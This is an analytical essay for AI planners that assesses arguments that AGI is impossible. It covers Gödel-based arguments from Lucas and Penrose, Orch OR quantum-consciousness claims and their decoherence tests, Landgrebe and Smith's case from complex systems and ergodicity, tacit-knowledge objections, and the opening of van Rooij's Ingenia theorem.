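Lucas also claimed that a machine which made mistakes and corrected them would still be subject to Gödel's theorems, and recent mathematics supports him. *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems* (Savelyev, 2022) studies machines that can withdraw their statements, and counts only the statements they never withdraw. For example, a machine could assert that each Diophantine equation (a polynomial equation to solve in whole numbers) has no solution, and withdraw the assertion if a search found one. The assertions it never withdrew would be exactly the true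 ones, although no ordinary program can list exactly those.

Savelyev proves versions of both incompleteness theorems for these self-correcting machines, on a condition slightly stronger than consistency. Self-correction therefore does not avoid incompleteness, and a defender of mechanism who relies on human error has to hold that some errors would never be corrected. But applied to all of humanity's mathematics, the theorem still leaves three possibilities: no self-correcting machine of this kind could produce that mathematics, the mathematics does not meet Savelyev's condition, or it will never include a proof of a certain true sentence.

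Penrose (1996) objects to replies that appeal to mathematicians' errors. He argues that these errors are correctable and that even a failed proof can contain good ideas. Alfred Kempe's mistaken proof that four colours are enough for any map supplied an important ingredient of the correct proof in 1976. Nearly all of science relies on mathematics, so Penrose thinks that calling mathematical reasoning fundamentally unsound puts science at risk. He has a point, and Chalmers, who defends the possibility of AI, chooses not to rest his case on human error. Putnam's and Benacerraf's replies would also stand even if mathematicians never made a mistake.

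### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are Diophantine problems that no human proof could settle, or both. He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

Let F be the arithmetical sentences that a given machine can prove, and K those that an idealised human mind could prove. Assume that every sentence in K is true, and suppose that the mind is equivalent to the machine, so that K and F are the same. Every sentence in F is then true, and by the first incompleteness theorem F lacks some true sentence. F also lacks that sentence's negation, because the negation is false. The mind can therefore neither prove nor disprove the sentence. So if the mind is equivalent to a machine, there are arithmetical problems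 it can never solve.

The argument does not exclude that possibility. Gödel accepted that a finite rule might generate all the axioms that people ever find evident. If so, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produced was correct. Whenever they could verify that a system was correct, they would find truths it could not prove, and because they did not understand their own workings, they would wrongly conclude that their minds had no limits.

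Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that no mathematical problem is permanently beyond human reason, but he did not think he could prove either claim. He expected a proof to become possible once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about truth, such as "this sentence is not true."

The second half of the disjunction matters little to planners. If some equations are forever beyond both people and machines, that does not rule out AGI, which only has to match what people can do.

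### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose offered a new argument that avoids Putnam's and Benacerraf's replies. Chalmers, who thought it much better than its predecessors, complained that it was buried so deep in the book that most commentators had missed it. In outline it runs as follows:

1. A mathematician supposes that F captures every method of mathematical proof open to her. In Penrose's shorthand, she supposes "I am F".
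2. Her methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On the supposition, that axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. The Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But she has just worked out that G(F′) is true, using only her own methods and the supposition. F′ contains both, so F′ can prove G(F′).
6. This is a contradiction, so she is not F. The same reasoning applies to every other formal system.

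The mathematician supposes that F describes her and derives a contradiction, without having to inspect F or find out that it does describe her. In Chalmers's version, she supposes that she *knows* she is F. Penrose replied that it is enough for her to suppose that she is F, a weaker assumption that would make the conclusion stronger.

Chalmers traced the fault to the claim that the mathematician knows her own methods are sound. His proof developed out of discussions with Daryl McCullough, who also reviewed Penrose's book, in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995). It assumes only a reasoner that can do arithmetic, is completely certain that it is consistent, and knows a little about its own beliefs. The reasoner knows that it draws simple inferences and that, when it believes something, it also believes that it does.

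The proof uses a sentence S that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe S. If the reasoner believed S, it would believe that it believed S. It would also believe that it did not believe S, because S is equivalent to that claim, so its beliefs would be inconsistent. The reasoner can follow this argument, so it concludes that if it is consistent, it does not believe S, and S is therefore true. Because it is certain that it is consistent, it comes to believe S, which makes its beliefs inconsistent.

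In this proof, certainty about one's own consistency leads to contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a machine. The contradiction in Penrose's argument therefore gives no reason to reject the assumption that the mathematician is a formal system. Chalmers concludes that people may well be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

Penrose answered that the reasoner falls into contradiction only because it has beliefs about everything. He restricted the argument to what he calls P-sentences, each of which asserts that a particular computation never stops. A reasoner that announces verdicts only on P-sentences, and is always right, can privately believe in its own soundness without contradiction. For this reasoner, "I do not believe this sentence" is not a P-sentence, so it never has to give a verdict on it. The example shows that trust in one's own methods need not be incoherent.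 But the reasoner in it is not a machine, and the example alone does not show that Penrose's steps are valid when written out in full.

Koellner tried to spell out Penrose's argument in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018). The argument needs a notion of truth that applies even to sentences about truth, which is where the paradoxes arise, and a similarly unrestricted notion of what people can prove. Koellner built a consistent system, DTK, with both. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable and Penrose's argument is invalid. Koellner objects that two of the argument's steps apply rules meant for sentences with a definite truth value to sentences that have none.

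Koellner also proved that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction, and that stronger assumptions about what people can prove do not change this. DTK leaves open whether the mind is a machine, even though it includes the kind of account of the paradoxes that Gödel had hoped would settle the question. Koellner suggests that the question may itself be one of those nobody can ever settle.

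### Attempts at repair

Corradini and Galvan (2022) still defend a version of the argument in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*. They claim that the two steps become legitimate if one interprets the sentences in question as arithmetical, but they call the result partially inconclusive. The repaired argument shows that if a machine can prove all the arithmetical truths that people know, then people know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the machine cannot derive. It does not show that such a machine is impossible, so it establishes much less than Lucas and Penrose wanted, because both had based their case on arithmetic.

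In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern concludes that no consistent theory can formalise Penrose's new argument in a straightforward way. Stern does find a reasonable theory of truth and provability in which Penrose's overall strategy yields a sound argument, but judges that argument intuitively implausible.

*Non-Computability of Human Intelligence* (Savelyev, 2018) works directly with Turing machines instead of formal systems. It uses an imagined conversation to show why a simpler version of Penrose's argument fails. An experimenter hands a person the description of a machine and says that it computes everything the person will print. The person replies that the machine must then be sound, so its Gödel sentence is true. The experimenter asks whether the person will print that sentence. An honest person has to refuse, because the sentence is certain only if the experimenter told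 the truth about the machine, and refusing is exactly what the machine would do.

Savelyev's version of the argument assumes less than Penrose's. It requires a person to be sound in only one limited respect, and Savelyev proves that some human being cannot be both sound in that respect and computable. A defender of mechanism can still hold that this person is computable and deny the soundness, as Turing did.

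According to Cheng, most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose not fully convincing but disagree about what is wrong with them. Chalmers places the error in the claim to know one's own soundness, Koellner places it in two particular inferences, and others doubt that people are consistent. Koellner is also sceptical of the debate's shared starting point, an idealised human mind with unlimited powers of deduction.

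Disagreement like this is common when a set of plausible assumptions leads to a contradiction, because rejecting any one of them removes the contradiction and people differ about which to reject. It need not mean that the critics are guessing. Penrose wants to reject mechanism, but to prove that this is the right choice he would have to establish all the other assumptions, and nobody has.

Penrose partly accepts this. He concedes that people might be following an algorithm they cannot know, or might be intrinsically unsound, but he finds these "logical possibilities" implausible. One of his reasons is that natural selection could hardly have produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics in ancestors who had no use for one. That is a respectable argument about evolution, but it isn't a theorem, and someone who cites Gödel to a funder as proof that AGI is impossible is claiming more than Penrose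 does here.

### What a machine would be unable to do

If Lucas is right after all, AGI, taken literally, is impossible, because a person could establish a machine's Gödel sentence or, equivalently, the consistency of its axioms, and the machine itself could not. Lucas called the question that machines cannot answer "niggling, even trivial".

A program that reasons in Peano arithmetic cannot prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but another program on the same laptop that reasons in set theory can, and the two could share their results. Lucas could treat the pair as a new machine with a new sentence it cannot prove, but that sentence would again be about the pair's own reasoning. If Chalmers is right, people cannot be certain of their own consistency either, so this limitation would give people no advantage over the machine.

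The gap that Lucas and Penrose claim between human mathematicians and machines could never show up in practice, because all the theorems that humans will ever write down form a finite list, and for any finite list there is a Turing machine that prints it. Their arguments concern what an ideal mathematician could prove given endless time. They do not imply that a machine will fail to prove any particular theorem that people have proved, let alone that it will fail at chemistry or fraud.

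Proponents of the argument from Gödel's theorems accept that machines could imitate much of human behaviour. Lucas allowed that people might build a machine to simulate *any* desired piece of human behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate every piece. Those pieces include breaking into a network and winning a stranger's trust. Savelyev considers the hypothesis that, for any human judge and any limited time, someone could build a machine that passes for a person in conversation, and writes that nothing in the 2018 paper contradicts it.

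Some people cite Lucas against AGI, but he even accepted that people might build a mind. Turing had speculated that machines might change in kind above a certain level of complexity, as a nuclear pile does above its critical size. Lucas replied that this could happen. If an artefact became so complex that nobody could predict it even in principle, and it answered Gödel's question correctly, he would say that its makers had created a mind, and he would no longer call it a machine. People could then bring new minds into the world either by having children or by building very complicated systems of "valves and relays". Lucas's conclusion is therefore partly a decision about how to use the word "machine", and a safety planner would be just as worried about the artefact under either name.

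Penrose's version of the argument is more relevant to safety. He holds that evolution gave people a general capacity for understanding that no computation can reproduce, and that mathematics is only where we can prove that computers lack it. If he is right, machines might lack something that people use in all kinds of unfamiliar situations, including many in which a dangerous machine would have to act. But this is a much larger claim than anything about Gödel sentences. It depends on whether the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, which logic cannot settle.

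## Testing arguments that the brain cannot be modelled on a computer

The main argument that AGI is possible starts from the human brain, a physical object that produces general intelligence. The laws of physics must therefore allow such objects. The argument holds even if nobody understands the brain, just as birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone could explain how a wing works.

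Someone who believes in an immaterial soul can reject the first premise, but the best-known critics of AGI accept it. Penrose calls himself "a very materialistic and physicalist kind of person", according to Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017). Landgrebe and Smith defend a strict materialism, and Denning locates tacit knowledge in the body. They dispute how much the example of the brain proves. It shows that living tissue can be generally intelligent after hundreds of millions of years of evolution and a long childhood, but not that a computer can be, or that people could build one that is.

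### From brains to computers

The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle would extend the argument to computers. It grew out of the Church-Turing thesis, a claim from the 1930s that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the stronger claim that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

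Landgrebe and Smith set out the resulting argument before they attack it:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate those changes as accurately as anyone likes, so nothing rules out simulating a brain.

If the simulation also had a camera and a keyboard, it could do any intellectual task that the original brain could do.

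Computers can already model some physical systems accurately. In his 2019 talk *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, Penrose gives the example of merging black holes, where physicists calculated the gravitational waves and the LIGO detectors confirmed the calculations. Using the known equations of quantum mechanics, an ordinary computer can also approximate the behaviour of any finite collection of atoms to any desired accuracy, though the calculation might take longer than the age of the universe. A quantum computer would solve some problems faster, but it can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't.

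Landgrebe and Smith are right that Deutsch's principle is not a theorem. It is a conjecture that every law of nature is computable, including laws that nobody has discovered. Physicists can't check this because they have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics.

Simulating a brain on a computer could be impossible because the brain relies on physics that no computer can simulate, as Penrose argues. It could also be impossible in practice because nobody can obtain the information needed to set up the simulation, as Landgrebe and Smith argue. Neither obstacle would rule out AGI, because a machine might do what a brain does without simulating one, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

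### Quantum collapse in the brain

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being in one place and being in another. Anyone who measures its position finds it in only one place. Physicists call this change collapse, and they disagree about what happens during it. The standard theory gives only the probability of each result.

Penrose thinks that collapse is a physical event and that gravity causes it. Mass bends space-time, so an object in a superposition of two places would put space-time into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose argues that this situation is unstable and lasts for a time of about

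τ = ħ / E

Here ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics, and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The more mass is in superposition, the larger E is and the sooner collapse comes. In the 2019 talk, Penrose said there was reason to believe that collapse happens "in a way that defies computation".

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might matter in the brain's microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls are made of a protein called tubulin. According to Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulin molecules enter a superposition of two shapes and stay in it until they collapse together. On this theory, each collapse is a moment of experience, and its result influences what the neurons do. If computers cannot calculate the results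 of these collapses, they cannot reproduce understanding that depends on them.

The formula ties the number of molecules to the time they must last. Ma and Wang (2026) explain in *Quantum theories of consciousness* that Hameroff and Penrose first chose 25 milliseconds, to match a rhythm of 40 cycles a second in the brain's electrical activity. That requires about 20 billion tubulins, the number in a few thousand neurons. Since 2014 they have also used a time of 10⁻⁷ seconds, which is much easier to achieve but requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins, one in every ten thousand in the brain.

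### How much of the quantum theory has support

Penrose's claim that collapse is uncomputable has the least support and matters most for AGI. If collapse were merely random, a computer with a source of random numbers could imitate it. His formula gives the time of a collapse but no rule for which result occurs. He thinks the results are uncomputable because of his argument from Gödel's theorems, which falls short of a proof. He told Nautilus that the brain must take advantage of quantum mechanics "where it goes wrong", and agreed that this calls for a science that does not yet exist.

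Physicists have tested one version of gravitational collapse. Lajos Diósi, who arrived at the same formula for the collapse time, added an equation for how collapse unfolds. Under his equation, all particles jiggle slightly, which makes charged particles give off radiation. In 2021 a team reported looking for this radiation with a germanium detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The detector recorded 576 events in about 62 days. Ordinary radioactivity was expected to produce 506, and the excess was not convincing.

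The more widely the theory smears out the mass of each atomic nucleus, the less radiation it predicts. Penrose had suggested using the nucleus's actual spread in position, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in the cooled germanium. The Gran Sasso result requires a spread at least about eleven times larger. XENONnT, a dark-matter detector, has since raised that minimum by a factor of about eight.

The Gran Sasso experiment excluded Diósi's equation combined with Penrose's figure for the smearing, according to *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), which Diósi co-wrote. Penrose never supplied an equation of his own, so his proposal predicts no radiation, and nobody has tested his formula directly. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) therefore goes too far in treating the result as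 a refutation of a prediction on which Orch OR relies. A planner should count Penrose's proposal as untested, which is better than refuted but gives no reason to believe it.

The best-known objection to Orch OR is that the brain is too warm and wet for quantum superpositions to last long enough. A superposition disappears when its surroundings interact with it in a way that depends on which state it is in, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly this would happen in neurons and microtubules. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have about a million ions in two places at once. Collisions with other ions and water molecules would end that superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink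 in the pattern of electric charge that was in two places along the tube. The nearest ion alone would destroy that superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, and the original version of Orch OR needs it to last 250 billion times longer.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agree with Tegmark about neurons but reply that his microtubule calculation concerns a different theory. Tegmark modelled kinks in superposition, whereas Orch OR proposes superpositions of tubulin molecules whose atomic nuclei are displaced by about their own width, a distance some ten million times smaller than the one Tegmark used. They also treat tubulin as a dipole, with positive and negative charges that partly cancel, and point out that Tegmark's formula wrongly makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises. With these corrections, they calculate that superpositions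 last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Ordered water and a gel of protein around the microtubules might lengthen this to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives two further calculations, one for disturbance by ions and one for disturbance by dipoles.

| Estimate | What is in superposition | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tegmark | A kink of charge in two places on a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
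| *Quantum Models of Mind* | A microtubule state, disturbed by dipoles | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | A microtubule state, disturbed by ions | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin in two shapes | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin in two shapes, shielded by ordered water and gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The microtubule estimates differ by a factor of up to a thousand trillion, so they depend heavily on the model. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review by sceptical physicists, agrees with Tegmark. The original version of Orch OR needs the most favourable estimate in the table, which assumes shielding that nobody has shown to exist around microtubules in a living brain. The later version needs coherence to last only 10⁻⁷ seconds, which the unshielded estimate by Hagan and colleagues would allow.

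Laboratory work has since given Orch OR's supporters some encouragement. Ma and Wang describe experiments in which energy from light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along microtubules, in a pattern hard to explain without quantum effects, and lasted around 10⁻⁸ seconds. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* adds that two anaesthetics shortened the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. But the microtubules were outside the body, and the energy belonged to electrons excited by light, whereas Orch OR needs superpositions of mass. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, which is sympathetic to the theory, argues that the evidence now justifies trying to measure quantum coherence in microtubules directly.

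In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and timed how long an anaesthetic gas took to stop them turning over when laid on their backs. The gas took an average of 69 seconds longer than before the drug, and the people timing the rats did not know which injections contained it. However, the sessions with the drug always came after the sessions without it, and rats can build up tolerance to the gas. In four rats that never received the drug, the time also increased by 69 seconds, over a longer series of sessions. Khan and colleagues calculate that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the delay in the main group. Ma and Wang report broadly similar results from a study in mice.

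Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, cites such findings in favour of Orch OR. These findings make it more likely that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules. But microtubules also carry materials inside neurons, so a drug that affects them could alter consciousness without any quantum computation. Even if quantum computation were clearly demonstrated in the brain, computers could still simulate it, because ordinary quantum mechanics is computable.

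### Whether people could build a device that uses the same physics

If Penrose and Hameroff are right, human understanding depends on a physical process that no Turing machine can reproduce, and AGI might be impossible on ordinary computers. But Penrose also maintains that the action of a conscious brain is a product of physical laws. If tubulin can use uncomputable quantum collapse in a brain, no law of physics prevents it from doing so in a laboratory.

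Engineers would have a good deal to start from, since every animal and plant makes tubulin and researchers already study microtubules in glass dishes. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) considers them as a basis for large quantum computers. A device that exploited collapse would not be a computer in Turing's sense, but it could still be an AGI. Building one might take a century, since it would require new physics and new engineering. So a planner who fully accepted Orch OR would have reason to expect AGI later and to watch research on hybrids of machines and living tissue.

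### The claim that nobody can model a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith need no new physics. In their 2023 book, they reason roughly as follows:

1. The only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
3. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, and it is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
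4. AGI is therefore impossible.

In this argument, a complex system is one whose parts affect each other, whose behaviour depends on context and which keeps exchanging energy with its surroundings, so that even the range of states open to it changes. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, classes every organism and every family as complex, along with the power station at Chernobyl once the fatal power surge had begun. The solar system, a car and a nuclear power station in normal operation are not complex by this definition.

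The formal part of the argument uses the idea of ergodicity. Suppose a rule T moves a system forward by one step and preserves the probabilities assigned to sets of the system's states. The system is ergodic if every set of states that T maps exactly onto itself has a probability of either 0 or 1. In other words, the states don't divide into separate regions that the system can never leave. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that if a system is ergodic, the average of any reasonable quantity over one long history equals its average over all possible states, so watching one case for long enough shows what is typical of them all.

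Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a wager from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player tosses a fair coin, and their wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if they win or by 0.6 if they lose. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, because a few extremely lucky players raise the average, while a typical player has about 52 cents. The average over many players is therefore almost useless for predicting what will happen to any one of them over time.

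A developer trains a machine learning system to make few errors on a set of examples and hopes that it will make few errors in use. Statistical theory supports this hope if the examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith next argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the later cases will always include some that the training distribution did not cover. If so, a good score in training guarantees nothing about later performance. They conclude that nobody can draw an adequate sample of human intelligence, and so no adequate model of it is possible.

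They are also unimpressed by the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range. They fairly object that the theorem does not establish whether training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate.

### Where the argument breaks

The wager is non-ergodic, yet two lines of code model it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurring patterns. That may be true, but their argument then depends on the lack of recurring patterns, because non-ergodicity alone does not make modelling impossible.

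Non-ergodicity also does not imply that the distribution changes. Suppose a thousand people each play ten rounds of the wager this year, starting with $100, and another thousand do the same next year. Both groups' results come from the same distribution, so a program trained on the first group would predict the range of results in the second very well. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a separate argument that the distribution changes. The world does change, so it is easy to agree that the distribution does too, but the amount of change matters a great deal.

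The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a system will fail. Drivers who learned in Leeds have no guarantee of coping in Naples, but most manage, because what they learned about braking distances still applies and they watch what other drivers do. A machine can likewise rely on things that stay the same, such as arithmetic and the behaviour of falling objects, and can take in new information while it works. Whether that is enough for general intelligence is a hard question of degree, and it can't be settled by a theorem about averages.

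On Deutsch's principle, Landgrebe and Smith claim only that nobody could ever get the information needed to compute a brain's workings, not that those workings are uncomputable. This would include the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information. In 2026 they conceded that simulation in principle is compatible with their thesis that the models are unobtainable in practice.

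This is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's book, which puts AGI beyond what is "even in principle achievable by means of a machine". They use "impossible" mainly to mean impossible for mathematical reasons, in the way that it is impossible to write a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Turing's proof of that result would hold however good our instruments became and however long we worked. Our ability to model the brain, by contrast, depends on instruments, data and ingenuity, which all improve. Their comparison with a perpetual motion machine fails for the same reason, since better measurement would not help anyone build one.

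They also reply that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, but only reproduce a single history of a non-ergodic system. The same is true of a real brain. A lawyer's brain follows one history through a world it can't forecast, yet the lawyer can still do legal work, and an AGI would not have to do more than that.

### Rapaport's reply

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) disputes the premise that an AGI must emulate a brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system does something, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Most AI researchers want the results. Human ability also varies widely, and a machine only needs to fall within that range. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who assume that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and prove that no ladder is long enough,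 when a rocket could get there.

Landgrebe and Smith wrote that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine to replace people at complex tasks in natural surroundings. Rapaport asks whether people make exact predictions in such surroundings, and they plainly don't. Every model leaves things out, including the ones in people's heads. A mind that took in everything would be too overwhelmed to act, so general intelligence may even depend on imperfect models.

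Rapaport also points out that "cannot" could mean either that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need to show the second but, according to Rapaport, mostly provide evidence for the first. They argue that any new mathematics would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Citing the two physicists is an appeal to authority, and people before Newton could have made the same prediction about physics. Rapaport adds that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith use for their account of complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

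Defenders of these arguments could answer that errors in an imperfect model of a complex system grow exponentially. Tiny errors in today's weather measurements, for example, ruin a forecast for next month. But forecasters take new measurements every day and start again. A person in conversation does something similar, listening to each answer before deciding what to say next. A machine that can keep observing doesn't need a model that stays accurate for long.

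### Whether the argument would also rule out brains

A child learns from a limited number of experiences in one place, then as an adult has to deal with jobs and technologies that did not exist during childhood. The distribution of situations the person learned from therefore differs from the distribution they face later, as it does for machines. If a changing distribution made general intelligence impossible, people could not have it either.

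Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They add that much of it is practical intelligence, which works unconsciously and for which nobody could ever supply training data.

This names the ability but does not explain it. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith must hold that the brain copes with novelty by some physical means, and their argument about distributions gives no reason why a machine could not use the same means. Even if nobody ever works out what those means are, a search might still find them. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of anything, by trying variations and keeping those that worked. Developers do something comparable when they train a neural network whose inner workings they cannot explain. To exclude AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have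 to show that every such search must fail, including searches nobody has yet thought of.

The case against modelling the brain on a computer gives more reason to think AGI is difficult than to think it is impossible. Evolution tested variations on countless animals in the real world, and people can't repeat that. A brain may start life with much built-in structure that no feasible amount of data could replace. A planner could therefore reasonably expect AGI to arrive later, or doubt that training on text is enough.

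### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

Dreyfus and Denning base their arguments on what people know rather than on how brains work. Most English speakers pronounce the "th" in "this" differently from the "th" in "thing", but few could describe the difference or even say that they make one. Smith uses this as an example of tacit knowledge, or knowing how. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that even science depends on tacit knowledge. Researchers sense that two sets of data don't quite match, or know whose results to trust, long before they can say why.

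As Landgrebe and Smith summarise him, Dreyfus objected to rule-based AI on the grounds that the logical statement of a thought is only the end product of a tiny fraction of mental activity. The rest depends on having a body and being familiar with a situation. People cross a crowded room without consulting any rules, and Dreyfus thought no list of rules could replace that familiarity.

Denning extends the argument from rules to all computation. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning misses: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and culture. He argues that computers need encoded data, and that people can't encode tacit knowledge because they don't know how their bodies hold it. His best evidence is Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write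 down common sense as a list of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which were still not enough to make programs experts.

Cyc is good evidence against trying to write knowledge down for a computer, but a system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to do that. To teach a computer the two sounds of "th", developers can give it recordings of speech with transcripts, and it adjusts itself until it can tell the words apart. They have to encode the recordings, which is easy, but not the rule for telling the sounds apart. Denning's premise is true of the data given to a computer, but his conclusion requires it to be true of the skills the computer learns as well.

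The critics' own writings support this reply. Smith counts speaking a language as knowing how, yet grants that specialised AI has mastered producing and interpreting language, as well as championship chess and Go. Landgrebe and Smith say that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, generated strategies that were absent from the examples its engineers supplied. Denning expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own that people cannot read. If machines can have knowledge that nobody gave them and nobody can express in words, then the fact that some knowledge is tacit does not by itself prevent a machine from having it.

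The way people acquire such knowledge supports the same conclusion. Denning's violinist can't explain the skill, but pupils do become virtuosos by listening, copying, practising and accepting correction. Polanyi described novice radiologists who at first see little in an X-ray image but gradually learn to see what the expert sees by looking at many images while the expert talks. The teacher does not state the whole skill in either case, but the performance shows enough of it for someone else to learn it.

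Denning replies that even if a robot could observe and imitate skilled people, it has no biological body and so cannot grasp how a musician feels while playing or how an audience feels while listening. That may be true, but like Searle's argument, it is about experience rather than what a machine can do. To show a limit on performance, Denning would have to name a task that a machine must fail because it lacks the feeling. Comforting a dying patient is perhaps the best candidate, but he would still have to show that a machine could not learn what to say and do from watching good nurses.

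The argument from embodiment also does not rule out machines with bodies. A robot with cameras and touch sensors can practise a movement thousands of times and learn from its own mistakes, so its knowledge need not come from anyone's description. Nobody has shown that the body must be made of living cells.

Smith's harder examples are less physical: settling a dispute, questioning witnesses after a road accident or commanding a special forces squadron. People learn such work over years, mostly from situations that nobody recorded, and a wrong decision may not be discovered until much later. Records of what was said may omit a glance or a silence that mattered. Machines might therefore lack the examples they would need to learn some of the most valuable human skills. Cameras, simulations and practice could reduce that shortage of data, and Denning does not prove that they could never reduce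 it enough.

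## Testing arguments that human-level ability cannot be learned from data

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even a developer with perfect data on human skills would fail to produce AGI. They offer a proof of this, called the Ingenia theorem. It belongs to complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Results in that field are easy to misread because most of them describe only the hardest cases.

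### Hard problems with easy cases

Suppose a host is choosing which of n people to invite to dinner, and friends have set conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". The host wants to know whether any guest list meets every condition. Trying every list takes 1,024 attempts for 10 people and 1,048,576 for 20, and each extra person doubles the number. Cleverer methods skip many lists, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case, meaning that its time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n².

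This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case of it would give us a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

The same NP-hard problem includes easy cases, such as those where every condition mentions only two people, as in "invite Ann or invite Bob". The host can try leaving Ann out, which forces Bob in, which may force someone else out, and so on. If the chain ends without a contradiction, the host keeps those choices and moves on to the people not yet decided. If it ends in a contradiction, the host tries inviting Ann instead, and if that chain also fails, no guest list works. Each person requires at most two chains, so a computer could handle a thousand people almost instantly.

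A code must be hard to break nearly every time, so cryptographers cannot rely on a problem that is hard only in the worst case. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* recounts that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who published a method for exchanging secret keys in 1976, hoped that the theory of NP-hard problems might one day provide a foundation for codes. Someone would first have to extend the theory beyond the worst case. Their own method relied on a different problem, which nobody has shown to be NP-hard.

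### The Ingenia theorem

Dr Ingenia has a supply of examples. Each one pairs a situation s, written as a string of n zeros and ones, with something a person might do in it. D is the probability distribution that the pairs come from. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s. To solve the problem that van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, Ingenia must use the examples to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

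Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin added to it. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, a random pick succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Ingenia's program would have to succeed 1.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia also needs only a small probability, δ(n), of finding such a program. Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

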